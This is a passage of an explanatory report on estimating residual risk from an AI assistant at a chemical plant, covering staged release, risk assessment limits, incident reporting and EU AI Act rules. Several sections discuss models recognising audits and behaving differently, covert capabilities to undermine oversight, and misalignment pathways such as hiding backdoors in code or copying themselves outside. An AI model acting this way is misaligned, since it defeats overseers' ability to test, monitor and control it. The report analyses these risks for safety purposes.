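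A bound of this kind can still be wrong. If solvent residue affects both the door sensor and the gas meters, they may fail together, and multiplying their failure rates underestimates how often that happens. The assistant might also cause extra leaks by telling an operator to open a valve. The plant therefore needs a separate bound for the assistant's advice, which will be hard to find because there is no equivalent of a lock for advice.

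The plant can also release the assistant in stages and cap the number of people exposed. If only four workers in one hall use it at first, a bad message can hurt at most those four, provided its effects can't spread to the rest of the plant. This limit also applies to failures that nobody has identified.

The harder decision is how fast to expand. After n messages without a dangerous one, the 3 / n limit on the failure rate still allows for up to 3m / n dangerous ones among the m messages of the next stage. Keeping this below one requires

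m ≤ n / 3

Each stage can therefore increase the number of checked messages by only a third, so going from 3,000 to 300,000 takes about 16 stages. A plant that runs 300,000 messages straight after the first 3,000 can't rule out 300 dangerous ones. Few companies would expand so slowly, which is a reason to keep controls such as the door locks in place throughout. Stages also reveal little about a later maintenance shutdown, or an attacker who waits until all 60 workers use the assistant.

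The worst-case bound is the most useful of the three for the doors and fans, where the plant can physically limit what the assistant does. Staged release suits the assistant's open-ended advice. The allowance gives the weakest protection because it changes nothing in the plant, but it makes the managers write down how much they assume is missing from the hazard list.

### How far to trust the numbers

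All these calculations depend on estimates. Rae and colleagues reviewed the evidence for QRA and found too little to show that it is generally fit for purpose. They distinguish the claim that its totals are accurate enough to support decisions from two weaker claims, that it improves safety more than similar work without numbers and that it is at least of some use.

They reject the accuracy claim. How accurate an estimate needs to be depends on how close it is to the limit. In one of their examples, an aircraft system may have at most one dangerous fault per million flight hours, and its estimated rate is 0.8. An error of more than 0.2 could make an unsafe system appear to pass. The plant's total of 20 can be further off, but it must still be within a factor of 2.5 of the truth.

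Experience rarely corrects such estimates. Rae and colleagues point out that if analysts predict one accident in a million years, 40 years without an accident is negligible evidence that they were right. Even if the true rate were one in 1,000 years, a thousand times higher, the plant would have about a 96 percent chance of getting through those 40 years without one:

(1 − 0.001)^40 ≈ 0.96

Researchers can instead ask several teams to assess the same plant, as in some benchmark exercises. If the teams get very different answers, the method can't be accurate. Agreement between teams doesn't prove that the method is accurate, just as matching hazard lists don't prove that the lists are complete.

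The evidence against QRA is also thin. Rae and colleagues traced one claim, that fault trees often underestimate risk by many orders of magnitude, to a hypothetical assertion. They believe that QRA, done well, probably helps people design safer systems. They recommend using it to find ways to manage risk, but not relying heavily on its accuracy. They add that many of its flaws also apply to assessments without numbers, so switching to a risk matrix would not solve the plant's problem. They also cite McDermid's observation, relevant to the assistant, that risk assessments seldom anticipate the losses that occur in large IT systems.

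### Adapting probabilistic risk assessment to AI

QRA is commonly called probabilistic risk assessment in the nuclear industry. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto and colleagues, 2025) proposes a version for AI systems with three parts. Assessors first look for hazards by sampling the "hazard space", working through aspects of the system such as its abilities, its knowledge and what it can access. They then trace chains of cause and effect forwards from the system and backwards from possible harms, and estimate the risk along each chain. The third part is a procedure for handling uncertainty and recording the assessors' reasoning. A workbook guides them through the process.

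At the plant, a forward chain might start with the assistant's ability to read the shift log and end with harm to a worker in hall B. A backward chain would start with a poisoned worker and trace back to anything the assistant could have done to contribute. Working in both directions should turn up more hazards than a list of known AI failures would.

This leaves fewer unnamed hazards but doesn't assign a probability to those that remain. The Good-Turing estimate can't supply one, because assessors choose what to sample. If they add up only the chains they found, anything they didn't sample counts as zero. A plant that uses the workbook would therefore still need an allowance, a bound or a staged release.

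### Activities that could not have revealed the problem

A plant's operators can do a lot of safety work without learning whether the plant is safe. Rae and Alexander (2017), in *Probative Blindness and False Assurance about Safety*, use the term "probative blindness" for an activity that gives people confidence in safety out of proportion to what they learn from it about real problems. They note that regulators typically assume that an activity that demonstrates safety would also have revealed danger, had there been any. When that assumption is wrong, the people who rely on the activity get false assurance.

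Probative blindness is a property of a particular activity, carried out by particular people at a particular time. A HAZOP of hall C that includes the filter worker may reveal that people often fill in the log after the job. Without her, the team might produce the same worksheet whether or not people did this. A safety poster can't be probatively blind, because nobody puts one up to find out whether the plant is safe. Probative blindness can occur even when people put in a lot of effort. Rae and Alexander observe that before Challenger exploded, NASA willingly spent substantial effort on safety issues but was very reluctant to believe there were real problems.

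To identify such activities in past accidents, they look for ones that were meant to provide new information but changed nobody's beliefs. They don't ask whether the beliefs were correct, since people can usually judge that only in hindsight. This criterion is awkward to apply to future decisions, because a good test of a safe system also leaves a confident manager's beliefs unchanged. It is better to ask in advance whether the activity would produce a different result if the system were unsafe.

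Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how much this matters:

odds of being unsafe after a pass = odds before × (chance of a pass if unsafe / chance of a pass if safe)

Suppose the managers think there is a 20 percent chance that the assistant would still mistake gas for a sensor fault after a run of real faults. This figure and the others are invented.

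| Activity | Passes if safe | Passes if unsafe | Chance of being unsafe after a pass |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The supplier fills in a general questionnaire | 100 percent | 100 percent | 20 percent |
| Staff ask 30 questions with an ordinary log | 95 percent | 90 percent | 19 percent |
| Staff replay logs from past near misses | 90 percent | 30 percent | 8 percent |

The first two activities could produce a lot of documentation and hardly change the odds. The plant's risk total is also weak evidence about unlisted hazards, because it would be 20 whether or not they existed.

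One way to check a hazard search is to see whether it finds problems that are already known. Anthropic's scan of 481 million records passed this check by finding the four known hacking incidents again. But it searched for signs of internet access, so it is weaker evidence about incidents that leave different traces.

Language models may recognise a test, which makes the remaining risk harder to judge. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic's tools indicated that Claude Mythos 5.2 treated the situation as a test, and let that shape a substantive choice, in 43 percent of its audit transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. A model that behaves well because it recognises an audit could get good results even if it is unsafe elsewhere.

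The 43 percent isn't the share of misleading results. cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much this awareness changes the model's behaviour, or even in which direction. The awareness could also make a model look worse, if the model takes risks in what it considers a simulation. The plant can test for this by sending questions from ordinary workers' phones, sending the same questions from an account labelled "test" while the halls are empty, and comparing the answers.

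### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, tries to judge residual risk on a much larger scale than the plant. One section covers misalignment, where a model acts on aims its developer did not intend. It considers the risk that a model with powerful access inside an organisation could tamper with the organisation's systems or decisions and so lead to a later catastrophe. Anthropic lists eight pathways to such an outcome, such as hiding a backdoor in code or copying itself to outside computers. It rated the overall risk "low", up from "very low" in its previous report, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

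Anthropic separates unlisted pathways from the eight listed ones and explicitly claims that its "threat modeling is sufficient", rather than silently assigning the unlisted ones a risk of zero. The claim seems to rest mainly on the company having thought carefully about pathways and found these eight, which is hard to distinguish from what any team could say after finishing its list.

Anthropic also claims that its models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to deliberately undermine its oversight. Much of the remaining argument depends on this claim. Finding no misalignment in tests and monitoring is good evidence if a model couldn't hide it, but a model that could might produce the same results whether or not it was misaligned. Anthropic acknowledges that its models might have stronger covert capabilities, or recognise tests more often, than it believes.

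Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), three researchers at the independent evaluation group METR, examined this argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training were good enough. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

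They were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. They based it solely on the internal version of the risk report, so they could judge Anthropic's argument but not test its models or monitoring. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions during that process.

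It can be reasonable to accept the conclusion while finding much of its support inadequate, because the parts of the argument rely on the list to different degrees. A monitoring program has to recognise something suspicious, so it works best against behaviour that somebody expected. Safeguards also have to be running, and the same blog post reports that Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a classifier, a program that screens for misuse. Limited capability, by contrast, blocks any pathway that needs more skill than the model has, whether or not the pathway is on the list.

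METR's argument that a system is safe because it isn't very capable works only if the harm requires skill. Secretly sabotaging a company over several months probably requires skill, including when it's done in ways that nobody has listed. The plant can't use this argument for its assistant, because sending two people into a hall full of gas doesn't require skill. The plant could argue instead that the assistant can't open the door.

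### How long a capability argument lasts

Anthropic (2025) used a similar argument for Claude Opus 4. It was moderately confident that the model couldn't reliably carry out complex sabotage while avoiding detection, but did not consider such general points sufficient on their own. Such an argument needs renewing for each more capable model, and it may fail sooner if the tests become too easy to establish an upper limit on the model's abilities.

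This had already begun to happen by June 2026. METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and couldn't establish an upper limit on the model's abilities with them. METR still thought the model was probably unable to fully and reliably automate advanced research projects lasting several weeks, partly because the results were consistent with the existing trend and the model made some poor choices. That judgement is reasonable, but it is weaker evidence than a test the model clearly failed would be.

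In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Ten weeks later, on 23 September, METR (2026) recorded its observations of Claude Mythos 5.2, which it considered a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. METR had therefore already seen a stronger model than Fable 5.1 when it published its misalignment review on 20 October. The conclusion about the July models needs checking before anyone applies it to the newer model, though none of this shows that the conclusion was wrong or that the newer model was dangerous.

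A rough formula gives the remaining time if capabilities grow steadily. Let M be how many times longer the tasks needed for serious harm are than the longest tasks the model can do reliably:

time left = doubling time × log2(M)

If M is 8 (an invented margin), three doublings are left. They would take 21 months at the seven-month doubling time from METR's original work on task length, or 10.5 months at a doubling time of three and a half months. If the team has overestimated the margin and M is really 2, only one doubling is left. Anthropic also warns that relevant capabilities might change suddenly with scale, in which case the formula could greatly overestimate the time left.

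METR considers periodic assessments of a whole company much more promising for judging misalignment risk than assessments of a single model at its public release. Periodic assessments can include models that a company uses internally before release or never releases. They should also be frequent enough that each one takes place before the estimated margin runs out.

A safety argument based on limits to the model's access can last longer than one based on what the model is unable to do. A better model still can't open a door lock that it can't reach through any network, although it may be better at persuading the operator to release the lock. The plant should therefore record when each argument expires. The argument about the door holds until someone changes the lock, its sensor or the approval procedure. An argument based on the model's inabilities expires when the supplier installs a new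 version, and the managers should then decide again whether to keep the assistant running.

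## Finding new hazards after release

Once the assistant is running, some of its mistakes will reveal hazards that the team never listed. The plant benefits only if somebody notices the mistake, records it and can act on it.

Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, describe how a hazard turns into harm. A condition in the system has no effect until a particular situation triggers it. The resulting event is a near miss if it could have hurt someone but didn't, and a harm event if it did. In hall B, the condition was the assistant's tendency to treat high readings as suspect after a run of sensor faults, and the situation was the presence of real gas. If the two workers had read their gas meters at the door and turned back, the plant could have added the same entry to its hazard list after a near miss, without anyone breathing vapour.

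### Records, reports and the power to stop

An investigator needs to know what information the assistant had when it sent a message. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) recommends keeping the technical context, such as user inputs and changes in permissions, and the organisational context, such as safeguards and approvals. For the plant, these records could include the following.

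| Record kept with each message | Question it helps to answer |
| --- | --- |
| Sensor readings and log entries the assistant received | Was there any sign that the gas was real? |
| Model version, managers' instructions and permissions at the time | Did the behaviour start with a change? |
| The worker's reply, and the door and fan records afterwards | Did anyone act on the message? |
| Who approved it, and which gas reading that person used | Did the approval add independent information? |

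Without the readings and log entries, the hall B message would look like an ordinary maintenance instruction. Even with a full record, the plant may not be able to tell why the model behaved as it did. The CDC warns that unexpected problems in workplace AI systems can be hard to trace to their source in the algorithm. But the record can show the conditions under which the failure occurs, which is often enough to choose a control. The logs also contain personal data, so the plant could store job roles instead of names and delete routine sessions after a few months.

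The plant also needs a way for people to report what its programs miss. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3 percent of incidents. A "this was wrong" button beside each message would let a worker report an error in one second, even in gloves.

Somebody on every shift must be able to stop the assistant without asking a manager or proving that it is at fault. The control-room operator is the obvious person. When the assistant is stopped, the fans go to full speed and the operator has to take over the messages, so the plant should practise stopping it in a drill. The safety manager should decide when to restart it, because a production manager has a reason to hurry.

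### When to reopen the assessment

A yearly review would come too late for most changes to the assistant, so the plant can write down in advance which events reopen which parts of the assessment. The examples here are invented.

| Trigger | Example | What the team checks again |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model update | The supplier installs a new version | Past near misses, recorded attacks, and every argument based on what the old model couldn't do |
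| New tool or permission | The assistant may now start a pump | The system boundary, the unsafe ways to use the pump, and the worst-case bound |
| New site | A second plant with a heavier solvent vapour | Sensor positions, gas limits, airflow and door locks |
| New user group | Contractors who write in Spanish | Test messages in Spanish, and the jobs those contractors do |
| Unexplained event | Fans in hall A slow down for three minutes at night | The saved records, and any similar events in older logs |

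Managers decide on new permissions, sites and user groups, so they can make reassessment a condition of approval. An update may arrive without anyone at the plant deciding on it, so the plant needs notice from the supplier and a program that checks the version number. Gradual changes, such as workers slowly starting to abbreviate their replies, are harder to catch because nobody approves them. For these, the team needs a numerical trigger for reassessment, such as one message in 20 containing words absent from the test set.

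The team should reopen the assessment after an unexplained event, even if the event did no harm. Closing the case as "a glitch" leaves the plant exposed to the same unknown cause. The team could stop the assistant from controlling the fans until engineers can reproduce the event or have a safeguard that works whatever the cause.

The supplier may already know about failures at other customers' sites. Under the July 2026 amendment to the AI Act, when another company takes over as the provider of a high-risk system, the original provider will have to inform it of "known limitations and failure modes", unless the original provider had clearly ruled out high-risk use. The plant can ask for the same information in its contract, even if it has no legal right to it.

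### What workplaces know about reporting

Accident statistics leave out many accidents. *Sources of Data For Use in Human Factors Studies* (Brazier, 1996) cites an estimate from Britain's Health and Safety Commission that up to two-thirds of accidents causing injury went unreported. The estimate is 30 years old, and it covers only injuries. Near misses may be reported even less often, because they are much harder to notice.

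A near miss is usually brief and leaves no evidence. Brazier found that people had trouble working out what might have happened, and that they needed to see some benefit in reporting and to trust that nobody would blame them. A worker who ignores a strange message from the assistant and carries on may not realise that she has anything to report.

Brazier got better results by starting from what people do at work, why they do it and which hazards are present. He recommends treating near-miss reporting as a "living risk assessment exercise" instead of an extension of accident reporting. At the plant, the safety manager could ask each shift, "When did you last ignore the assistant, and what would have happened if you hadn't?" From the answers, the manager would also learn what prevented the harm. If it was usually a worker's own suspicion, the plant has been relying on a control that isn't in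 its records.

Shift logs are another place to find new hazards. Brazier surveyed log books and handover reports and found human errors and incidents that nobody had formally reported. An entry such as "went back for the meter, hall B smelled odd" is effectively a near-miss report.

Wei and Heim examined nine American industries with established reporting, including aviation, nuclear power and healthcare. They found that few reporting systems serve both learning and accountability, because people won't volunteer information to an organisation that may fine them for it. The plant should therefore keep near-miss reports separate from disciplinary cases. It also needs someone outside the production line to receive the reports, since Brazier found that most companies were unwilling to record failures that incriminate their own managers.

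Asking several groups uncovers more failures than asking one. The US aviation regulator has at least eight voluntary reporting programmes, for pilots, technicians, flight attendants and others. In its database of collisions between aircraft and wildlife, air traffic staff supplied 7 percent of the reports and added details to another 7 percent. At the plant, contractors and control-room operators will see different failures from those the maintenance staff see.

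### Public databases of AI incidents

Volunteers and international bodies collect AI incidents from news reports and public submissions. The AI Incident Database accepts alleged harms and near harms. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) reports that it held 1,366 incidents in March, drawn from 5,499 reports. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a larger monitor that uses software to group news stories into events.

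These counts depend on how each database defines and groups incidents. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) notes that both databases can group related events into one story, but considers their totals a reasonable lower bound for most kinds of harm because so many incidents go unreported. For example, a wrong instruction that a worker at a chemical plant quietly ignored would almost never reach a journalist. Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for recording near misses in AI, though older high-risk industries have such systems.

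Wei and Heim point out that the databases also often lack the detail an engineer needs to learn from a case. They are still useful for finding hazards to consider. MIT sorts real incidents by the same domains as its AI risk repository, so the team can look up cases of over-reliance and ask whether each could happen in hall C. The team should not use the incident counts to estimate how often incidents will happen there.

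### How well incidents match the listed risks

*The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) examines the documentation that developers publish with their models on the hosting site Hugging Face. It compares the risks mentioned there with those in MIT's research-based list and with 869 incidents in the AI Incident Database.

| Category | Developers' mentions | Researchers' risks | Recorded incidents |
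| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Malicious use | 4 percent | 17 percent | 22 percent |
| Misinformation | 10 percent | 6 percent | 13 percent |
| Privacy and security | 3 percent | 12 percent | 8 percent |
| Over-reliance and loss of human agency | 0.6 percent | 7 percent | 2 percent |
| Social, economic and environmental harm | Under 2 percent | 18 percent | 4 percent |

These shares measure how much attention each category gets. They don't measure how complete the list is, because even a category with only 4 percent of the mentions is on it. News coverage also distorts the last column, since a deepfake scam is more newsworthy than a worker who has stopped carrying her gas meter. A more practical warning for the plant is that only 14 percent of the model descriptions had a section on risks, and about 85 percent of those sections contained nothing substantive, usually just the unfilled template.

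In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) tested whether companies had listed a kind of risk before it caused an incident. They gathered 9,001 incidents from three databases, up to September 2026, and the risk sections of financial filings from 328 companies registered with the US securities regulator. Language models sorted both into MIT's 24 subdomains, and human coders checked samples. For 1,901 incidents, the researchers could compare a company's filings from before and after.

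Half of these incidents involved a kind of risk that the company listed neither before the incident nor in its next regular filing. Another 44.5 percent involved a kind it listed both times. When a company had not listed the kind of risk beforehand, it added it afterwards in only 9 percent of cases. Broader categories change the results little. With seven broad domains instead of 24 categories, 42 percent of incidents would still have had no match.

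Financial filings cover risks that matter to investors, however, so a company could track a hazard carefully in its engineering records without mentioning it in a filing. The study also looked only at the next filing, so it would miss risks added later. The plant therefore can't use the 50 percent figure to estimate how incomplete its own list is. The differences between groups are more informative. Filings covered 67 percent of system failures but only 2 percent of harms to society at large, such as disinformation. Companies had listed the risk beforehand in 58 percent of incidents when they supplied the AI system, and in 24 percent when they used someone else's, as the plant does.

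The share of incidents with no matching company warning fell from 68 percent in 2022 to 26 percent in the first half of 2026. Companies may have become better at anticipating trouble or may have added broader warnings. Allmendinger and colleagues found that almost half of the valid matches relied on a general sentence about the company's AI. When the risk was already listed, only 2.7 percent of incidents led the company to add text about the specific technology, product or harm.

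### Monitoring and reporting in EU law

Article 72 of the AI Act (AI Act Explorer, *Chapter IX*) requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and review experience from use, under a written plan, to find out whether anything needs immediate correction. Article 9(2)(c) then requires them to evaluate other risks that emerge from this data.

A hazard discovered through monitoring is a known risk from then on, so the provider has to deal with it under Article 9(2)(a) of the AI Act on the next pass through the risk management process. The article describes risk management as a "continuous iterative process" over the system's whole life. This resolves an apparent gap in Article 9(2)(d), which, in the version on AI Act Explorer, requires measures against risks identified under point (a) and doesn't mention those discovered through monitoring.

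Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents to the authorities. According to Sidhu and colleagues, these are deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of fundamental-rights obligations. Providers have two days to report disruption of critical infrastructure, ten to report a death and 15 to report anything else. Near misses don't count, so if the two workers in hall B recovered from a headache within an hour, the provider would probably have nothing to report, even though the same message could kill someone next time.

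None of this binds the plant's provider yet, because the EU has postponed the obligations for high-risk systems (Data Protection Report, 2026). The European Commission published draft guidance and a reporting template for Article 73 in 2025.

Separate rules already apply to the developers of the most capable general-purpose models, but the 2026 test-environment incidents have exposed the limits of those rules. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argue that OpenAI's July incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. According to TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, no reporting deadline obviously applies when a model does something nobody intended and no harm follows. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, relays a November report that the Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many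 incidents occurred and how they changed their risk assessments in response.

The plant can set a stricter rule for itself, such as telling the supplier about every near miss within a day.

### Reading the hazard log over time

If the team finds 18 new kinds of failure in the first quarter and nine in the fourth, the assistant may have become safer, or the reviewers may have become tired. Comparing the hours spent on review helps tell these apart, but tired reviewers can work just as many hours and notice less.

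A better check is to hide known failures among the copied records that reviewers read. In this invented example, the team hides 20 each quarter.

| | First quarter | Fourth quarter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sessions reviewed | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| New kinds of failure found | 18 | 9 |
| Hidden failures found, out of 20 | 16 | 8 |
| New kinds, corrected for missed failures | 22.5 | 22.5 |

Dividing the number of new kinds of failure found by the share of hidden failures that the reviewers caught gives 18 / 0.8 = 22.5 and 9 / 0.4 = 22.5. The two results are equal, so the whole apparent improvement came from a weaker search. These figures are rough, because 20 hidden failures are a small sample and reviewers probably recognise a known kind more easily than a new one.

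The number of near-miss reports can rise even when the number of near misses does not. If 40 near misses occur each quarter and workers report one in five, the plant gets eight reports. If workers come to trust the reporting system and report two in five, it gets 16. If a manager treats the increase as bad news, or rewards shifts with few reports, workers will soon report less even though near misses are just as frequent.

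The team should also sort events by whether they were already on the list.

| Event (invented) | On the list? | Where to look |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Someone has wedged the hall B door open for the third time | Yes | The control. The lock may be too slow for the job |
| Fans stayed at half speed during a filter change | Yes | The control. The door switch may have stuck |
| A Polish message lost the word "not" | No | The search. The team may have tested only in English |
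| The assistant sent one worker's instruction to another after they swapped phones | No | The search. Nobody may have asked how shifts share phones |

If a hazard already on the list causes an incident after release, its controls are weak, and more brainstorming won't fix them. An incident caused by a kind of hazard that wasn't listed means that identification is weak, so the team should ask which method could have found that hazard and use it on the rest of the system.

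This sorting works only if the entries are specific. A team with the entry "wrong instruction" could count all four events as listed and conclude that its search was excellent. It should count an event as listed only if the controls recorded for that entry would have prevented the event if they had worked.

### Where experience comes too late

Some harms are so severe that the plant has to list the hazard before the first case occurs, such as a wrong instruction that could cause an explosion and destroy hall A. Brazier notes that a low accident rate over many years does not rule out a major accident.

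Other failures leave no record. If the assistant fails to send a needed warning, the log contains no message to review. A worker who breathes slightly too much vapour every week may fall ill years later, and nobody will connect the illness with a fan setting. Sidhu and colleagues add that the companies running a system may be unable to detect harms spread thinly over many people. Regular air measurements and health checks can catch some of these cases because they don't depend on anyone noticing an event.

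Models may also change faster than evidence accumulates. Suppose the assistant sends m messages a day, the supplier replaces the model every T days, and staff check every message without finding a dangerous one. With 95 percent confidence, the failure rate is below 3 / (m × T) per message. The highest plausible number of dangerous messages a day is then

m × 3 / (m × T) = 3 / T

If the plant gets a new version every 90 days, it can never rule out a rate of one dangerous message a month, however many messages the assistant sends. To rule out more than one a year, it would have to keep the same version for three years. Ten plants using the same version could lower the 90-day limit to one dangerous message per plant every 300 days by sharing their records, provided their conditions really were alike.

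Near misses recover part of the missing evidence because they usually outnumber accidents. Let h be the chance that a dangerous message of one kind hurts somebody, and r the chance that a worker reports it when it doesn't. The chance that the plant receives a report before the first injury is

r × (1 − h) / (r × (1 − h) + h)

| Chance that the message causes harm | Workers report one near miss in five | Workers report half |
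| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 20 | 79 percent | 90 percent |
| 1 in 2 | 17 percent | 33 percent |
| Certain | 0 | 0 |

Better reporting is most useful where other controls already make injury unlikely. In a plant, gas meters and door locks keep the chance of injury low, which gives staff time to learn from mistakes. Where a single message almost always causes harm, reporting can't warn anyone beforehand.

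Staged release limits how many people the first failure can affect. It protects less against an explosion, which can harm people who have never used the assistant.

Some of the evidence also survives a model update. The team can replay every recorded near miss on the new version before it sends anyone a message. Five years of records on how often the lock sticks or workers leave their gas meters behind will still be useful after the supplier has replaced the model 20 times.
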